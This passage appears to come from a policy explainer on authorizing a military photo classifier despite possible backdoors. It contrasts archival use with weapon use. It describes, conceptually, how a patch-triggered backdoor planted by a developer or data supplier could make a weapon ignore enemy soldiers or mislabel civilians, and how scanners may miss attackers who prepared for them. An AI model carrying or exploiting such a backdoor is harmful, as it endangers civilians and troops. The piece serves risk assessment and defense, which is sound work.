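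| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Use | The classifier sorts archived photographs for analysts. No other system acts on its labels. Analysts also review a random 5% of the photographs it labels "civilian". |
| What we claim about the file | The installed file is the one the developer signed on March 3. We checked its signature on delivery, and we check its digest every time the system starts. |
| What we claim about its origin | The developer's signed record names four data suppliers. We have vetted the developer and two of the suppliers. |
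| What we claim about its behavior | The classifier misread 212 of 10,000 photographs that we drew at random from the archive. A scanner that caught 80% of the backdoored models in its last trial did not flag it. |
| What we do not claim | We have not ruled out a backdoor that the developer or a data supplier planted, or a natural trojan. The scanner's trial did not include attackers who had prepared for that scanner. |
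| Who accepts the remaining risk | The authorizing official, by name, accepts this risk for the use above for 12 months. New weights, a new use or any automatic action based on the labels ends this acceptance. |

The army can check each claim in the statement, except that the origin claim relies partly on the developer's honesty. The test result applies to ordinary photographs from this archive, so the statement does not extend it to photographs that an adversary has prepared. Naming the official matters because otherwise the supplier, the testers and the users can each assume that somebody else has accepted the risk. ai.mil, a Pentagon website on AI, lists questions for teams that plan to deploy AI, including who this official is and whether the team has a plan for monitoring and incidents.

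The statement's limits are tolerable for this use. If the classifier has a backdoor, analysts may find some photographs late or never. That could be a real loss, but nobody acts automatically on the labels, and the random review gives the analysts a reasonable chance of noticing the problem.

### The same classifier in a weapon

Now suppose the army wants the classifier to help a weapon distinguish enemy soldiers from civilians. The same signature, records, test results and scan would no longer be enough. Enemy soldiers wearing the patch could advance without the weapon responding. A different backdoor could make the classifier label civilians or friendly troops as enemy soldiers.

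The official also can't treat the risk of a backdoor like the failure rate of a machine part, because a backdoor would be in every copy of the classifier. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the classifier has a working backdoor, and the army installs it in 200 weapons. Matching digests show that all 200 run the same weights, so there is a 0.5% chance that they all fail in the same battle, at a time the enemy chooses. If 0.5% were instead the failure rate of a part, the army would expect one of the 200 weapons to fail and could repair it.

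A person who approves every strike can prevent an attack on a civilian if they have enough time and some evidence other than the classifier's label. However, their review does not help when the weapon fails to propose a strike on a real target. To reduce that risk, the army could add another kind of sensor and a classifier that shares no data with the first. It could also train a voting system on photographs that its own staff took and labeled, although this would make the system somewhat less accurate.

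DoD requires weapon systems that use AI to go through the full authorization process and to comply with its separate directive on autonomy in weapons. NIST's outline would help only partly, because it assumes a system of moderate impact. For a weapon, the official should ask whether the unit could still defend itself if the classifier failed completely against this enemy. If it could, the official can explain how in the statement. If it could not, none of the provenance evidence, test results or scans available today would justify signing, and the official should refuse authorization.
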